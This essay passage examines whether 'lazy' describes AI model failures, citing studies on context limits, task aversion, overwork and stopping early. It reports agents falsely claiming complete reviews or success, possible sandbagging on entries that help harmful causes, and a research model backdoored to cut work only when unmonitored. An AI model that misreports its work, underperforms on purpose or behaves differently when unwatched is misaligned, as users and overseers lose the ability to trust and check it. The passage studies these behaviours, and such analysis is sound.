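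She assumes that exactly one of three explanations is the cause, and starts by giving an aversion a 20% chance, a habit 40% and a brevity line 40%. After each test, she multiplies each figure by the chance of the result under that explanation, then rescales the figures to add up to 100%. She tests the reward first, and the list is still short. The chance of this was 40% if the cause was an aversion and 80% if it was either of the other two. Multiplying gives 0.08, 0.32 and 0.32, which rescale to 11%, 44% and 44%.

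| What happened | Aversion to effort | Stopping habit | Brevity line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| She offered a reward and the list was still short | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| She numbered the items and the list was still short | 14% | 30% | 56% |
| She split the job and got every batch in full | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| She had the line removed and got all 50 | 2% | 12% | 86% |

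Numbering the items failed, which counted mostly against the habit. This slightly raised the probability of an aversion, although the test produced no sign of one. Splitting the job solved her practical problem but did little to distinguish a habit from a brevity line, since short batches should work in either case. Removing the line was the most informative test. If she had done it first, that test alone would have raised the probability of the brevity line from 40% to 74%.

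If the offer of a reward had produced all 50 descriptions, the probability of an aversion would have risen only from 20% to 43%, because a full list could also have come up by chance.

Repeating a test helps much more than choosing a clever one. One full list after the line's removal is 4.25 times as likely if the line was the cause as under either of the other explanations. Eight full lists in ten tries are about 3,700 times as likely. Anthropic's engineers needed a broad set of tests to find that their 25-word limit had caused a 3% drop on one of them, because a loss that small doesn't show up in a handful of answers.

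The calculation leaves out combinations of explanations. A brevity line may make the stop token more likely, and this effect would be larger in a model that already has a strong tendency to stop early. Removing the line could then produce 30 descriptions instead of 12 or 50, and the owner would have to add a fourth explanation to her table.

She may also be unable to remove the line, because most users can't edit a system prompt, but she can give the same request to the same model in another product. If it returns all 50 descriptions several times in a row, something about the first tool is probably responsible, though she won't know whether it is the prompt, the effort setting or something else its makers chose.

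## What the word wrongly suggests

The shop owner who got 12 product descriptions instead of 50 might call her writing tool lazy and mean only that it leaves things out. But calling a person lazy usually implies something about why they did less and whether they will do it again. Calling a model lazy can likewise suggest that it is tired, doesn't want to do the work, has decided to get away with less, and will do the same with other jobs. All of these suggestions can be wrong even when a user is right that descriptions are missing.

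### Fatigue

Under the five conditions, a tired person isn't lazy, because tiredness is an excuse. But people often talk as if a lazy model were getting tired, because an agent that works carefully at the start of a long session can become careless later, as a tired person does.

Exertion tires people because it changes their bodies, and rest reverses the change. Answering requests doesn't tire a model this way, because it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The same network writes the first and last lines of a session, and the provider is usually running copies of it for many other people at the same time. If work wore the model out, the effect would carry over into new chats.

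During a session, only the text the model reads before it picks each token changes. A decline must therefore come from that text, the software around the model, or chance. The text may have filled up with irrelevant material, or with abridged answers that make another one likely. The software may have discarded something the model needed. In the Claude Code case, the bug deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that a user had left for more than an hour, so the agent got worse after sitting idle.

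Context anxiety may play a part too. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 200,000-token context window, would often declare a large task finished just before the window filled up. Opus 4.6 had a million-token window and tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. If the agents wore out after a fixed amount of work, Opus 4.6 should have stopped at about the same point as Opus 4.5. However, they are different models, and these are one person's impressions from unusually hard projects.

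Greenblatt guesses that training taught the models to finish before they ran out of space, since an unfinished attempt probably fails. He also describes behavior that looks much more like exhaustion. After a certain point the agent seems "desperate to exit" and does any further task as minimally as possible, although its wording doesn't sound desperate.

One could test whether text length or prior effort makes an agent stop early by pasting several hundred thousand tokens of someone else's finished work into a new session, then giving the agent a long job. The agent hasn't done any work yet, so if it still stops early, the length of the text is the likelier cause.

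### Reluctance

Reluctance is harder to dismiss, because models do avoid some work when they can. Wang and colleagues measured an aversion to tedium, which supports the idea. But rewards failed in Zhou and Ackerman's competition, which seems to count against it, since a reluctant person will usually do the work if given a good enough reason.

However, Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote essays and similar texts, which are not the kinds of work that Wang and colleagues found models avoiding. If the models weren't reluctant to write these texts, the incentives had nothing to overcome. The result would count against reluctance only if it held for dull work, such as an assigned list of 160 temperature conversions.

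The tests of tedium aversion made each model choose between a shorter list and a longer one, but a model that always picks the shorter list may still like the task. To show that models dislike a task, a study has to let them do neither. *Social Priors* includes this option and gives opting out a value of zero, so a score below zero means the model would rather not do the task at all. Such a score would be good evidence of reluctance to take on a task, but not of reluctance to finish one.

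Models also avoid some tasks for reasons that have little to do with effort. When Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, all of them tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time, based on an estimated gap of 310 points on a chess-style rating scale. Yet telling someone that their business plan won't work takes no more writing than praising it. The models avoided obscene questions even more strongly, and among professional tasks they preferred scientific and technical work to real estate.

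These estimates depend on labels that language models gave the questions, and those models agreed only moderately. Still, if models are reluctant, much of their reluctance seems to be about the subject of a request rather than the effort it takes. A user who thinks only of effort might shorten a request when saying that blunt criticism was welcome would have helped more.

### A will to shirk

A shirker knows what he owes and chooses to withhold it. The unfinished job alone shows neither the knowledge nor the choice.

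Suppose a clerk has to check 80 files and checks only 11. She may have misread the instructions or lost her place, which is an ordinary omission. If she then reports that she checked all 80, she has also falsely claimed completion. If she left the other files alone so that her employer would lose a lawsuit, she was strategically underperforming. People might call her lazy in all three cases, but a manager would try to prevent a repeat differently in each.

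#### False claims of completion

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. They asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, and recorded everything it did. They counted an agent as having looked at a file if it saw even one line found only in that file. All the files together fitted in every model's context window, so lack of space was not a reason to skip any.

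In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. Another model then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had seen. The table gives results for four of the models, in 100 runs each.

| Model | Saw every file | Disclosed the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
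| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

If "lazy" means skipping files, Grok 4.6 was the laziest of the four models. It was also the least likely to claim falsely that it had read everything, though it usually didn't mention the skipped files in its report. Across all 12 models, agents disclosed this in only 19.6% of incomplete runs.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that saw every file. Agents that said their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users knew to look again.

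Smyth and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents might claim to have done work they hadn't, though they tested neither. Training may have rewarded reports that only looked complete because graders couldn't tell them from reports that were. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did what they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This looks more like a habitual way of ending a report than a decision to hide a particular gap.

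The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't carry over to everyday work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real programming sessions in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. Each dispute took the user an average of 4.3 further messages.

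In one case, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back because the agent's routine discarded every instruction it received. The agent had done the work incorrectly and reported success without checking, so "laziness" could only describe its failure to test.

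Greenblatt finds that if he asks an agent whether it completed the full instructions, it typically says at once that it hadn't. He thinks the agent might have known "at some level" that its work was incomplete, though he is unsure. It may also have noticed only when asked, because the question prompts it to compare the request with the work, which nothing may have made it do before. In the same way, a man may realise he forgot the milk only when his wife asks whether he got everything. The agent's admission therefore doesn't show that it was hiding the omission.

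Better evidence would be an agent noting in its reasoning that it was skipping a section, then reporting that the section was done. According to the Redwood Research post, the agents usually skipped things without stating a reason, and they tended to skip parts that were harder or that they were more likely to get visibly wrong. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded them for leaving out work that might have exposed a failure. If so, they learned to avoid looking bad, which can take a lot of effort.

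#### Doing worse on purpose

Zhou and Ackerman found underperformance that does look deliberate. They repeated their writing competition with a sponsor who would fund a harmful cause if the entry won, and compared the entries with ones written for a competition with no sponsor. After refusals were removed, the entries for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The win rate was lowest for grant abstracts, at 29.9%. The researchers write that the effect "looks like sandbagging", another name for strategic underperformance.

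If the models were holding back to hinder the sponsor, they weren't being lazy. A speechwriter may work hard to make a dictator's speech dull. The result also contrasts with the failure of rewards, since the models did no better for causes they favoured but worse for causes that most developers train models to avoid.

The lower quality doesn't show that the model was acting strategically, though. A prompt that mentions something harmful could make a model write cautiously and vaguely, regardless of how that affects the sponsor. The filters may also have missed some partial refusals. A useful variation would have the sponsor fund the harmful cause only if the entry lost. A model trying to hinder the sponsor should then write as well as it can, while a model that had become cautious should still write badly.

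A model that does less work only when nobody is watching would look even more like a shirker. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a small model with "task laziness", which cuts lists short only when its system prompt indicates that nobody will review the answers. The researchers planted this and four other bad habits to test methods of auditing models. This is not evidence that any deployed model behaves this way, but an auditor might reasonably look for the habit.

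Hidden laziness is difficult to detect. Ten standard methods for drawing out a hidden habit failed to distinguish models that had one from models that didn't. The researchers instead retrained a small fraction of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the habit, expecting a model that already had it to learn it faster. This worked for all five habits, but laziness usually required retraining a larger fraction of the parameters than the others did. Even the model with the planted laziness struggled to relearn it when the fraction was small.

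### A stable character

If laziness were a lasting trait of models, they should do too little in other situations as well, but several studies from 2026 found agents doing too much.

Calling AI systems lazy can wrongly suggest that they avoid unnecessary work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports along with code that already included the fixes. The agents should have left the code alone, but the five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

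The agents often edited the code without first trying to reproduce the bug, which could be called laziness about checking. But telling them to reproduce it first made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and led GPT-5.4 mini to make even more needless changes. Some agents edited the code after realising that the bug was gone. Telling them that making no change was an acceptable result did help, and GPT-5.4 mini then correctly left the code alone 88.5% of the time instead of 60.5%. Raising its reasoning effort had no significant effect.

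The same agents also did too little. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 code with a failed or partial fix, it left the code alone 71% of the time, compared with 65% for finished code. It fixed the bug in 9% of these cases, compared with 27% when there was no earlier attempt at a fix. Neither "lazy" nor "overzealous" accounts for both results. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training consists mostly of tasks that need some change, which teaches agents to make changes but gives them little practice in deciding whether to make one.

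Agents can also read too much. In Yin and Feng (2026), *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, the motivating example is a request to replace one icon on a web page with another that is already in the project. A capable agent may reread the icon library and re-examine the whole site before changing two lines. Yin and Feng measure the waste as:

redundancy = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

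A score of 4 means that the agent used five times what the task needed. The paper compares different policies on 121 simulated edits. One policy started with a small estimate of the job and read more only when a check failed. It succeeded every time and opened 92% fewer files than a cautious policy that read widely first. This shows how much such a policy can save in a simulator, but the paper stresses that it doesn't measure any deployed agent. The live test with GPT-4o, now an old model, also found excess reading, but less of it.

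A third kind of overwork is continuing when there is no point. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool, then made the tool return irrelevant paragraphs. When asked about each result, the models whose judgements they recorded called it useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. The other two stopped more often, but most agents usually searched until they ran out of turns.

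The models would often have done better to stop searching. When Zhang and colleagues made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without that requirement, it answered only one of them. The researchers also tried putting a price on each search, which would give a lazy system a reason to stop early, but the three smallest models still answered only at the deadline.

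These studies show that how much work an agent does depends heavily on the kind of task and on how the instructions define success. Because they mostly used different models, they don't show that a single agent does all three of skipping files, rewriting working code and searching in vain.

### What the mistake costs

A user who thinks a model is lazy will probably urge it to try harder. This sometimes helps a little, and entries produced with such urging did win more often in Zhou and Ackerman's competition. But a slightly better answer may confirm the user's diagnosis, so she never checks the effort setting or opens a new session. Pressure can also backfire. When Gloaguen and colleagues' instructions told GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code, it left finished code alone only 36.5% of the time. Greenblatt writes that agents often found excuses to get around his instructions against stopping early,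 and that the methods that eventually worked slowed the agents down and caused other problems.

The word also shifts blame from the company to the model. During the Claude Code dispute, complaints about a lazy agent were at least partly about a default that Anthropic had lowered. Companies are also responsible for how they train their models. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it then trained the model to admit failure on impossible tasks. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Blaming the models won't fix this, but customers can ask OpenAI what it plans to do about it.

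Laziness is a minor vice, so applying the word to reward hacking, as Yoshua Bengio did, can make a serious problem sound trivial. Greenblatt lists "laziness and overselling incomplete work" among the ways current models are misaligned, meaning they don't do what they are supposed to do. He worries that AI companies will soon hand over safety research to such models. The results of that research are hard to check, and he thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it.

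The word can also make an ordinary fault look sinister, because shirking implies a choice. Someone who believes a model chooses to withhold work may wonder what else it is hiding. Greenblatt considers the problem potentially catastrophic if nobody solves it, but he doesn't think it reflects a coherent hostile goal or intentional sabotage. He attributes it to a jumble of tendencies that happened to score well in training. If he is right, developers' time would be better spent improving grading than searching the model for a secret plan. In April 2026 he thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be much smaller within a year on work like his, but he expected it to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

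### In defence of the word

The word "laziness" is useful because it is short and everyone understands it. Complaints about laziness also get responses. OpenAI replied to them publicly in 2023, and the dispute over Claude Code in 2026 ended with Anthropic publishing a list of its mistakes. A more technical complaint, such as one about the distribution of response lengths, might have taken longer to get a reply.

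People check the work of someone they think is lazy, and checking helps whatever the cause. Ma and Liu recommend asking the same model, or another one, to list which requested items are missing, then sending that list back for a second attempt. They interpret the omissions in their own tests as a failure to comply rather than a lack of ability, and suspect that training against long answers was responsible, but the second attempt would be just as useful if they were wrong about the cause.

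However, general suspicion is a poorer guide to what to check than a list of known kinds of false claim. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look for false claims in 419 reports. In one version, they asked whether it could find any. In the other, they had it compare each claim with the logs, following a procedure based on the kinds of false claim they had already catalogued. The second version scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 percentage points more than the first. A user who suspects laziness will also look for missing work, so she may not notice that the agent has rewritten code that was fine.

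The usual replacements have problems too. Calling a model "efficient" implies that it finished the job with fewer resources. A review that skips 69 of 80 files uses fewer resources but doesn't finish the job. Yin and Feng calculate redundancy only for successful runs because using fewer resources on a failed run doesn't save anything.

"It's just statistics" is true in that a model picks each token by probability. But it picks the tokens of a complete list the same way, so the phrase doesn't explain why a list is short. The phrase can also make omissions seem random and hard to reduce. Some are quite regular, though, and developers can reduce them by retraining a model on longer examples.
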